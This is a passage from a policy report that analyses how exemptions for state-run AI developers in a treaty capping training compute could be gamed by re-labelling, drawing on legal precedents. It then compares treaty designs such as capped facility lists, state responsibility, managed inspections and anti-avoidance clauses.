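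The rule gives much less protection if the exemption itself depends on a body's status under national law. Suppose the treaty exempts "bodies that form part of the state under national law", and a party passes an emergency decree that makes a company such a body. The party would be arguing that no breach had occurred, because the treaty made national law decisive, rather than using national law to excuse a breach. The other parties could still allege bad faith, but they would lose the simpler argument that a national decree can't change an international obligation.

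A government in a real crisis could also plead necessity under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility. It would have to show that the prohibited training run was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, that the run did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other parties, and that the government had not helped create the danger. A government racing to train the most capable model would struggle to meet those conditions, because its own training might be part of what alarmed its rivals.

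## Changing the named developer to gain an exemption

Re-labelling means changing the named developer of a model to gain an exemption, while the work stays much the same. The engineers, chips and code stay where they were, but the paperwork lists a ministry instead of a company, or the reverse. Officials who seize a developer, or force it to work for them, change its status against its will, but under an owner-based exemption many developers would welcome the change and might propose it themselves.

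A real transfer of control can look the same on paper as a nominal one. The difference shows when the old and new developers disagree. Suppose a company sells its AI laboratory to a ministry partway through a training run. Control has moved if the ministry can stop the run, dismiss the chief scientist and withhold the finished weights from the company. But it has barely moved if the company still manages the laboratory under contract, holds a permanent licence to the weights and can buy everything back at a fixed price after the run. Such terms may be in side agreements that inspectors never see.

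A company might permanently give up control purely because the exemption made the sale worthwhile. That wouldn't be re-labelling, so a rule against sham transfers wouldn't stop it, but someone would still have trained a model that the ceiling would otherwise have prevented.

### How the label can change

The least disruptive method is for a ministry to sign a contract ordering a training run that the company has already planned, perhaps for a small fee. The ministry would then pay little and direct the run only on paper. Inspectors could compare dates, because chip orders and data purchases from before the contract would suggest that the company had planned the run itself. But a developer that knew about the exemption in advance would sign the contract before buying the chips.

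The parties can also transfer legal ownership of the chips or the model weights. A company could sell its chips to a state agency and rent them back, which is an ordinary way to finance equipment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips, but its provisions on routing, custody and receipt seem written for chips that physically move, so a sale that left them in place might not count. Ownership of weights is even easier to transfer, because the agency can become the legal owner of the file while the company keeps a copy and the right to use it.

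In a secondment, a company lends its engineers to a state institute for the length of a training run. The engineers then appear on the institute's payroll as its employees. Better evidence of who really employs them would be who promotes them, whose shares they own and where they go when the run ends.

A government can seek an exemption for private firms by spinning out a ministry's AI team into a company that the managers own, with the ministry as its only customer. This takes more work than a contract, because the new company needs its own premises, security clearances and bank accounts. The ministry also takes some risk, because managers who own their company may eventually find other customers.

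Finally, different owners can each carry out one stage of the training. Each owner may really direct its own stage, so nobody has to pretend.

### A model trained in two stages

Suppose negotiators adopted Scher and colleagues' limits, 10^24 FLOP for a new run and 10^23 for further training of an existing model, but exempted state developers. A state laboratory uses 10^26 FLOP to train a base model, a general model that others can adapt. It gives the weights to a company, which uses another 5 × 10^22 FLOP to adapt the model for its customers.

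| Training | FLOP | Limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, by the state laboratory | 10^26 | None, because of the exemption | Lawful |
| Adaptation, by the company | 5 × 10^22 | 10^23 | Lawful if inspectors approve it |
| Base model, if the company trained it | 10^26 | 10^24 | Prohibited, at 100 times the limit |

Neither developer breaks the rule, yet the company ends up with a model it could not lawfully have trained itself. The company did one two-thousandth of the computation. On the chips in the running example, training the base model would take ten weeks and adapting it would take about 50 minutes.

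The adaptation is above the draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve it. But the company could avoid this procedure by cutting the adaptation to 9 × 10^21 FLOP or by using the base model without further training. Limiting the company's training therefore can't make up for exempting the laboratory's training, unless the treaty also restricts who may receive the weights.

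The table does not include the facts needed to tell whether this is re-labelling. It is not if the laboratory planned the base model for its own purposes and later shared it. It is if the company designed the run, lent the laboratory its engineers and had a right to the weights from the start, because the laboratory then contributed little beyond its name.

### When re-labelling pays

Re-labelling pays when the value of the exempt run exceeds the cost of restructuring plus the expected penalty:

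V > C + p × F

Here V is how much more the exempt run is worth than the best run the developer could lawfully do without the exemption, C is the cost of restructuring, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that an exempt model would earn a company $2 billion more than the best model it could lawfully train without the exemption, restructuring costs $100 million, and the company has a 10 per cent chance of being fined $1 billion. The expected costs are $200 million, so re-labelling yields an expected gain of $1.8 billion. The fine would have to be at least $19 billion to deter re-labelling at the same chance of being caught.

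The condition treats the company as if it acted alone, which makes the treaty look stronger than it is. A government that wants the model may pay for the restructuring, and that same government would normally be responsible for punishing the company. The penalty then depends on what foreign governments can prove and what they are willing to do about it. If the exemption depends on a formal test and the new paperwork satisfies it, there may be no breach to punish, and the expected penalty is close to zero.

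Several arrangements described earlier in this report make it easy to change the named developer. On a shared supercomputer such as Lux, the change may only require charging the job to a different project account. In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, a company's engineers can do the state's work without becoming civil servants. Cooperative research agreements let the partners set their own value on staff time and computing, which helps if the exemption depends on who paid the most. In China, joint laboratories and researchers with two employers are so common that another would attract no attention. If the exemption depends on an ownership threshold, selling a few per cent of the shares may be enough. A compulsory order can also mean that a willing company does not have to explain the change to its shareholders.

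### The American rule on affiliates

Export controls that name companies, such as the US Entity List, create a similar incentive, because a listed company can own others that aren't listed. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that under the older standard, the restrictions cover a listed company's branches but not a legally distinct subsidiary, unless officials list the subsidiary too. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* calls this a loophole that let foreign companies get around the restrictions.

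On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced the Affiliates Rule to close this loophole. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the rule extended export restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties owned 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. Holdings were counted together, so a company would fall under the rule if three listed companies each owned 17 per cent of it. An exporter also had to obtain a licence if it knew that a listed party owned part of its customer but couldn't find out how much (International Trade Insights, 2025).

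The rule was in force for six weeks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the department suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs* (2026), China extended its suspension of several trade measures by two months at the same time.

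Six weeks was too short to show whether listed companies would reduce their shareholdings to 49 per cent. But the suspension shows that a government may trade away even a workable rule against re-labelling. The United States could suspend the rule alone because it was its own regulation. It would need the other parties' consent to suspend a similar rule in a treaty, although they might agree in return for its consent to suspensions of their own.

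### Huawei's sale of Honor

The Affiliates Rule would not have covered the best-known sale of this kind, Huawei's sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and tightened the restrictions in 2020, which cut the company off from advanced chips. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor to a new company in Shenzhen. The buyers included more than 30 phone dealers and a company owned by the city government. Huawei said it would keep no shares and have no part in Honor's decisions.

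Honor's managers and thousands of its staff moved to the new company. By January 2021 it had agreements with American suppliers including Qualcomm and Intel, and in the third quarter of that year it was China's third-largest smartphone seller. In August 2021 a group of Republican members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to list Honor as well, arguing that the sale was a way to get around the controls. American agencies reportedly disagreed about whether to do so, and Honor stayed off the list.

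After the sale, Honor received the treatment that Huawei had lost, with many of the same people still making the same kind of phones. The sale was probably more than a relabelling, because Huawei gave up the brand and its profits, and Honor became a competitor. There is no public proof that Huawei kept control through a hidden agreement, though outsiders would have struggled to find one. Under an AI treaty, inspectors might miss a sham sale if they ignored continuity of staff, but relying on it would lead them to treat every former part of a restricted company as if nothing had changed.

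### Lenders that borrowed the status of tribes

American payday lending is a closer parallel to an exemption for state developers, because private lenders there claimed a government's legal status. Native American tribes have sovereign immunity, which protects them and their agencies from many lawsuits, including suits by states to enforce limits on interest. From 2003, Scott Tucker, a Kansas businessman, made agreements under which tribes became the nominal owners of his lending businesses. The tribes received about 1 per cent of the revenue, while Tucker still ran the businesses from Kansas and controlled their bank accounts.

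In December 2016 California's Supreme Court ruled against lenders connected with the scheme, holding that a business claiming a tribe's immunity must prove that it is an arm of the tribe. Formal ownership was not enough, and the court also considered how and why the tribe had created the business, who controlled it and where the money went. A federal jury convicted Tucker of racketeering and other crimes in October 2017, and a judge sentenced him in January 2018 to more than 16 years in prison.

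The courts eventually determined who really ran Tucker's businesses, using much the same evidence that treaty inspectors would want. But the arrangement lasted about ten years, and the businesses took in more than $2 billion between 2008 and 2013 alone. The courts could also compel testimony and bank records from everyone involved. Inspectors would be investigating a training run that lasted ten weeks, and the named developer would be a national government that could classify the documents.

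### Government developers and contracts in two American texts

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI safety, does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The exception sets no minimum contract value or share of funding, so a very small contract could qualify. It is still narrow, because it lifts only the conflicting duty and, on the ordinary meaning of the words, would not cover a subcontract with a private defence company. Developers may also remove national security information from the documents they publish, so most secrecy clauses need not conflict with the law. The risk is that a company and an agency could deliberately write a conflicting term into their contract if both wanted to keep something from California.

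SB 53 has no express exemption for government developers. But it defines a frontier developer as a "person", and American courts often presume that this word excludes the government itself. A state also can't normally regulate a federal agency without Congress's permission. The law therefore probably wouldn't apply to a federal laboratory that trained its own model, but it is arguable whether it would apply to a contractor running the laboratory.

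Under the federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a federal contract would not exempt a developer from writing a report on its model. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a developer delay its public report on a model that it supplies under national security confidentiality, but only if it sends the report to the Commerce Department first.

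The bill doesn't exempt government developers by name either, but its definitions might leave some of them out. It covers an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and an army laboratory that kept its model on a classified network could argue that it doesn't operate in such commerce. The heavier duties, such as annual audits, also apply only to developers that have had more than $50 million in gross revenue over three years, and a publicly funded laboratory might have no revenue. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes a supporter of the bill who describes its targets as a "handful of companies", so this gap may not have worried the sponsors.

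Both texts exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers only risks from that activity, so a company with a federal contract would still have to assess the other risks of its model.

In the two-stage example, the company's model would exceed the 10^26 threshold under both texts, because both count the computation in the original run together with later adaptation. But both also define the developer by the computing power it used in training, so the company could argue that it used only 5 × 10^22 FLOP and that the laboratory was responsible for the rest.

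The FRONTIER Act would make some kinds of re-labelling visible. Large developers would have to register, and a privately held one would have to name everyone who owned 5 per cent or more of it, including former owners from the past five years. It would also have to update its registration when it transferred ownership of a frontier model. These rules would reveal many spun-out companies and sales of weights, but a secondment or a new project account on a supercomputer would not appear in the register. An emergency order to stop work on a dangerous model would bind the developer's successors and cover modified versions, so it would still apply after a sale.

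The financial penalties are small compared with the $19 billion in the earlier calculation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, false information in the register would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, or $700 million over a ten-week run, and those responsible could go to prison.

California's exception for contracts may not last. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that both the FRONTIER Act and a rival draft from Anthropic would override the state's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

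### The costs that might deter a developer

The case for tolerating an owner-based exemption is that a company takes on obligations when it becomes part of a state programme. It may lose the freedom to choose its customers or publish its research, and its staff may need security clearances, which are generally closed to foreign citizens. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months. Some employees would leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, about a dozen reportedly resigned, and the company decided not to renew the contract.

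These costs are large for a company that makes its money by selling a model quickly and widely. They would deter it most reliably if the state kept the only copy of the weights. If the company in the earlier calculation received a fee of $150 million instead of the $2 billion, its costs of $200 million would exceed its gain. If secrecy rules only halved the $2 billion, the company would still gain $1 billion from re-labelling, five times its costs.

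The compute limit itself would weaken the deterrent. A researcher who dislikes military secrecy can now move to another frontier company, but under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, no private company could offer comparable work. The exempt programme might therefore attract people who would otherwise have left. The company would also give up less commercial freedom, because its alternative would be selling a much smaller model. A stricter limit on other developers would make the exemption more valuable and reduce what a developer gives up to get it.

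Most of these drawbacks disappear if the exemption is for private firms. A ministry that moves its laboratory into a company can write its secrecy rules into the contract, and the staff may get higher pay than the civil service allows. The ministry's main risk would be losing control of the company, but it could reduce that risk by remaining the only customer and keeping its own copy of the model's weights.

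## Ways to write a more stable exemption

Lawyers could use four tests to distinguish state developers from private ones: majority ownership, governmental authority, effective control of the training run, or the source of most of the funding. The table applies them to a private American company with defence contracts, a private Chinese company with a few army contracts, a Chinese state-funded institute, a US national laboratory run by a contractor, and the running example.

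| Developer | Majority ownership | Governmental authority | Effective control | Source of funds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US company with defence contracts | Private | Private | Private, unless officials direct the run | Private |
| Private Chinese company | Private | Probably private | Private, on the public evidence | Private |
| Chinese state-funded institute | Usually no answer, because it has no shareholders | Probably private | Open | State |
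| US national laboratory | State site, private contractor | Probably state | State, if officials direct the run | State |
| Running example | Private | Private | Open | Private, with a 40 per cent state share |

The tests agree about the two companies, but the result for the Chinese company is less reliable because outsiders can learn much less about what officials have ordered it to do.

The institute is part of the state under a funding test but probably private under a governmental authority test. For the national laboratory, the result of the ownership test depends on whether the drafters mean ownership of the buildings or of the company that employs the scientists. The running example looks private under every test except effective control, where the result depends on who directed the training run.

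Negotiators would know in advance whom each test favoured. A test of governmental authority would probably exempt American weapons laboratories but not Chinese institutes, while a funding test would exempt both. Combining the tests doesn't help much. If a developer had to pass all four, only a laboratory that the government owned, staffed and directed would clearly qualify. If passing one were enough, the exemption would also cover Chinese institutes and perhaps the running example.

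### The case for exempting state programmes anyway

Some governments may refuse to sign a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into their secret programmes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, even those that have nothing to do with AI. A government might also sign and then cheat. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a party is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. With an exemption, the other parties would at least know which laboratories were outside the rules.

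An exemption for state bodies can also be simple. Each party could name three or four laboratories in an annex, so no court would have to decide what "governmental authority" means.

The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing is a partial precedent. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because, as Scher and colleagues note, underground tests were hard to detect. Exempting them made agreement possible. The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their testing underground, where they carried out most of the tests in their history. An exemption for secret AI programmes could likewise move the largest training runs into those programmes.

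Finke also observes that governments accepted intrusive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk. If they came to fear AI as much, they might not insist on an exemption. But the recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, never had to open their weapons programmes to those inspections. The nuclear precedent is therefore weak evidence that either country would open a military AI laboratory.

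### A closed list of facilities with a cap on computing power

A treaty could require each party to name its exempt facilities when it signs, and could cap the computing power at each one. A party would need the consent of the others to add a site or raise a cap.

Two treaties are good precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the battleships that each navy could keep and limited their total tonnage. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets each party run one small facility for making the most dangerous chemicals, for purposes such as testing protective equipment. The party may hold no more than a tonne of these chemicals, and no reaction vessel at the facility may exceed 100 litres. The limit on vessels keeps the party from making a large quantity quickly, and a limit on chips would restrict training in the same way.

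The cap would have to be low. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 chip performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so

maximum FLOP a year = number of chips × 3.1 × 10^22

| H100 chips at the exempt site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Maximum FLOP in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | One year | 10^24 |
| 320 | Five weeks | 10^25 |
| 3,200 | Four days | 10^26 |

An exempt laboratory with 3,200 H100 chips, which would cost about $100 million at 2025 prices, could complete the example training run within a year. With 320, it could reach ten times the proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but would remain far behind the largest commercial runs of 2025. If the treaty capped the number of chips, it would have to count each newer chip as several H100s. It would also have to limit how long a run may last, because a government could otherwise keep one going for years.

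Inspectors could enforce the cap without seeing what the chips compute. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left, but had no right to enter the site. At a listed data centre, inspectors could count the chips at installation and then check deliveries at the gate. But chips are much easier to hide than missiles, so inspectors would have to search small vehicles too.

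If a listed laboratory secretly rented its machines to a company, this design would still limit the company to models within the cap. Re-labelling would still be possible, but companies would gain much less from it than under other owner-based exemptions.

The list's main weakness is that it covers only the sites a government admits to having. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might allow chips to "go missing" and divert them to a secret data centre. The state could plausibly deny this as long as some chips disappeared for ordinary reasons. A cap can also shift competition to whatever it leaves uncapped. After the Washington treaty limited battleships, the navies competed in large cruisers, whose numbers it had not limited. Governments with capped laboratories would have a similar reason to compete on algorithms, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computation.

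### State ownership combined with non-commercial use

The law of the sea has a two-part test for government ships. Article 96 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a ship immunity on the high seas if a state owns or operates it and uses it "only on government non-commercial service". Other states may not board or arrest such a ship. A state-owned tanker that carries oil for sale fails the test because its use is commercial. Warships have immunity under a separate article.

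This immunity protects a ship from foreign enforcement but doesn't free its government from the rules. The High Seas Treaty, a newer agreement on protecting marine life, is closer to an exemption. Article 4 excludes warships, military aircraft and naval auxiliaries completely (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, 2023). Most of the treaty doesn't apply to other government vessels on non-commercial service, but their governments must still ensure that they act consistently with it "so far as is reasonable and practicable". The treaty took effect in January 2026 with 83 parties (IISD, *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, 2026), so this formula is still acceptable to many governments.

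A training treaty could limit its exemption to runs where a state body owns or operates the project and nobody uses the model commercially. The running example would not qualify, because the company keeps the weights for its own business. A model that a national laboratory trained only to maintain nuclear weapons would qualify. A state institute that publishes its weights is a harder case, because any company can build a product on the model even though the institute sells nothing.

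Courts have made a similar change in deciding when someone may sue a foreign government. Under the older rule of absolute immunity, only the defendant's identity mattered, so nobody could sue a foreign state without its consent, even over an unpaid bill. Most countries now follow restrictive immunity, under which a state loses its immunity for commercial acts.

Communist governments, which ran much of their countries' trade, resisted the change. Czechoslovakia declared in a reservation to the 1958 High Seas Convention that government ships in commercial use also had complete immunity, according to the maritime law service i-law. In 2008 China's foreign ministry told the Hong Kong courts that states had absolute immunity regardless of the nature or purpose of their acts, as quoted in Conflict of Laws' *China's Draft Law on Foreign State Immunity Would Adopt Restrictive Theory*. China changed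 its position in a 2023 law, which lets people sue foreign states in China over commercial activities that take place there or directly affect the country, according to Conflict of Laws' *China Adopts Restrictive Theory of Foreign State Immunity*.

Both leading AI powers therefore accept that a state's activity matters as well as its identity, but they may disagree about which activities are commercial. American courts consider only the nature of an act. Government bonds, for example, are commercial in American law even if the state issues them for a sovereign purpose (Transnational Litigation Blog, *China Adopts Restrictive Theory of Foreign State Immunity*). Chinese courts must also consider the act's purpose, according to HSF Kramer's *PRC adopts commercial exception to state immunity* (2023). The Diplomat (2023) gives the example of a state buying food abroad to relieve a famine, which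 looks commercial by nature but not by purpose.

If a ministry pays a company to train a model for air defence, an American judge would probably treat the contract as an ordinary purchase, while a Chinese judge could treat it as national defence. Drafters could avoid the dispute by replacing "non-commercial" in the exemption with facts that inspectors can check. For example, the exemption could end if anyone sold or licensed the model, or if a company received a copy of the weights.

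Even with a better definition, the condition would let a government train an exempt model for its army and sell it two years later. The defence exemption in the EU's AI Act has the same drawback. The design also sets no limit on size, and secret military programmes, which worry rivals most, meet its conditions most easily.

### Making each state answerable for every developer

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union proposed that only states should be allowed to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private companies too. They settled on Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. The state must also authorise its companies' activities and supervise them continuously.

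A training treaty with the same rule wouldn't need to classify developers. The government in the running example would be responsible for the training run even if the company had directed every step, so neither side would gain by arguing over the ministry's 40 per cent. Such a rule goes much further than the ordinary law of attribution.

Such a rule could also include inspections, as the rules for deep-sea mining do. Under Article 153 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states, state enterprises and private companies may mine the international seabed, but each needs a written plan of work that the International Seabed Authority has approved. State enterprises and companies also need a sponsoring state, which must help ensure they comply. The Authority may inspect every installation used for the work, regardless of who owns it.

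It is hard to decide which state should be responsible when a project crosses borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for its own part. Space law is stricter about damage. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state counts as a launching state if it launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the territory or facility, and each launching state is liable for all the damage. Under a similar rule for AI, the company's home country, the country with the data centre and any government that paid for the training run would each be responsible for the whole run.

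Making a government responsible for a training run does little good if other governments can't find out about the run, and the Outer Space Treaty created no inspectors for satellites. Payment after the event is also a poor remedy for a dangerous model. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor crashed in northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, half of what Canada had claimed. Debris can be collected and its cost added up, but a government that has copied a prohibited model's weights can keep using them after it pays.

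### Managed access in place of an exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no exemption for armies, even though the facilities it covers may hold military secrets. Any party may request a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory, and the inspected government has no right to refuse. But it may negotiate managed access, which sets limits that protect secrets while still letting inspectors check whether the government is complying. Its staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned or controlled substances. If they keep inspectors out of a room, they must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance another way.

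At a military data centre, hosts could cover labels and screens while inspectors counted chips and read power and network meters. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, though they admit that other parties might consider this unfair. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such a centre could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only short, verifiable statements of compliance. That would require much more secure hardware than exists today.

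Britain held practice challenge inspections at its own military sites while governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and China could each do the same at one of their own data centres before either promised to admit the other's inspectors. A trial would show which secrets inspectors could infer from data such as power readings, and whether they could still detect a large training run.

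The chemical precedent has a serious gap, because no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. The procedure might deter cheating anyway, but nobody has seen it work against a government trying to hide something. Delay would also be a bigger problem in a data centre, because chemicals leave residues, whereas an operator can delete files and reassign the chips within minutes. Scher and colleagues would require access within 24 hours and surveillance of the site until then, but inspectors would also need continuous records from before the request.

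The draft's voting rule is weaker than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft, an inspection needs the consensus of a council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Drafters who want managed access to replace an exemption should use the chemical rule, because a veto would in effect exempt the two countries that matter most.

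Nuclear inspections follow a different approach, set out in paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement between the IAEA and states without nuclear weapons. A state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that doesn't involve explosives, which in practice means fuel for submarine reactors. The state must promise not to use the material in a weapon and must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it.

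No state is known to have used the paragraph, although Australia and Brazil have both begun talks with the IAEA about their planned submarines. The arrangement worries arms-control specialists because the fuel could go uninspected for decades, and some submarine reactors use uranium that is also suitable for bombs.

A training treaty could copy paragraph 14 by letting governments withdraw chips for military uses other than large training runs. Inspectors would know how many chips had been withdrawn but not how they were being used. This would be riskier than the nuclear version because the IAEA can measure returned uranium and work out whether any is missing, whereas a returned chip carries no trace of the models it helped to train. The duty to report quantities is still worth copying, because the parties could combine it with the kind of cap described for listed facilities.

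### Clauses against avoidance

Whichever design the parties choose, a developer could still try to qualify for better treatment by changing its paperwork. Three additional clauses would make this harder.

The treaty could presume that every run above the ceiling is covered until the party claiming an exemption proves otherwise. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further by treating any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Honest governments would want some protection against false accusations. The law of the sea requires compensation when a warship boards a foreign ship on suspicions that prove unfounded, if the ship did nothing to justify them. A training treaty could likewise compensate a developer when inspectors wrongly stop an exempt run.

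A second clause would make a model's status follow its weights. Anyone who received an exempt model would have to count all the computation that went into it:

counted FLOP = FLOP in the original run + FLOP in all later training

In the earlier two-stage example, where a company lawfully adapted a state laboratory's base model, the company's model would now count as slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, about 100 times the ceiling, so the company could not have it. The clause should also apply when the company does not train the model further.

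Developers can also transfer some of a model's abilities without moving its weights. In distillation, they train a new model on an existing model's answers, which takes much less computation. The clause would therefore have to cover training on an exempt model's outputs, which inspectors would find harder to trace than a copied file. Published weights are even harder to control, since nobody can recall them after thousands of people have downloaded them. Aarne and Petrie describe hardware that could keep a model from moving to unapproved chips, which would enforce the clause better than a promise would.

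The third clause would require advance notice of any change in who fills the six roles in a run. Scher and colleagues propose such notice for chip transfers, and drafters could extend it to cover shares, contracts and staff. An emergency seizure would need an exception, with notice as soon as possible afterwards. The clause should also fix the developer's status for the whole run, because a government could otherwise announce a change and then claim the exemption for a run already in progress.

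A dispute over an oil tanker shows how carefully drafters would have to word this. American forces began pursuing the *Bella 1* in December 2025, when it was reportedly flying Guyana's flag without being registered there. During the pursuit it acquired a Russian registration and a new name, *Marinera*. The Americans seized it between Iceland and Scotland on 7 January 2026, on the ground that it had no nationality.

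Under Article 92 of the law of the sea convention, a ship may not change its flag during a voyage "save in the case of a real transfer of ownership or change of registry". The Financial Times reported that a Russian company had acquired the tanker in December, according to Meduza's *A new precedent* (2026). According to CNA's *The Shadow Fleet's New Flags Challenge Order at Sea* (2026), even a change of ownership on paper might satisfy the exception.

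The convention also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but this is a weak safeguard. According to McLaughlin (2026), in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea doesn't treat the link as a condition for granting nationality. Other states can't refuse to recognise a flag just because the flag state supervises its ships badly. McLaughlin concludes that the Russian registration was probably effective and that the seizure is hard to justify under this part of the law, although the governments may have unpublished information.

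The exception for a "change of registry" nearly cancels the ban on changing a ship's flag during a voyage, because an owner changes the flag by registering the ship elsewhere. A treaty on AI training with a similar exception for a change of developer would have the same fault. Drafters could avoid it by barring any change of status during a training run.

### How the designs score

The table applies the three tests of stability to each design, assuming that the treaty also contains the clauses against avoidance.

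| Design | Does it clearly cover or exclude each run? | Can other parties check it? | Is a run's status hard to change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed list with a cap | Yes | At the listed sites, but not at hidden ones | Yes, if every party must agree to changes |
| State ownership and non-commercial use | Partly; "commercial" is open to argument | Poorly, if the programme is secret | During the run, yes; afterwards it depends on tracing the weights |
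| Each state answerable for all its developers | Yes, except for some cross-border projects | Only if the treaty adds inspections | Yes, because developers have no separate status |
| No exemption, with managed access | Yes | Better than the others, but untested for AI training | Yes, for the same reason |

All four designs would apply the ceiling to the running example unless its data centre were on the closed list, and nobody would need to find out who had directed the training run.

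Making states answerable works best alongside managed access for inspectors, because governments need to find a training run as well as know who is responsible for it. Neither design accommodates a defence ministry that refuses all inspection of its computing. If such a ministry could block the whole treaty, a short list of capped facilities would be the least harmful concession, since the other parties could calculate in advance how large a model it allowed. They could also require non-commercial use so that the ministry could not sell that model. On its own, this requirement would be the weakest of the four designs, because a secret programme could still train a model of any size.
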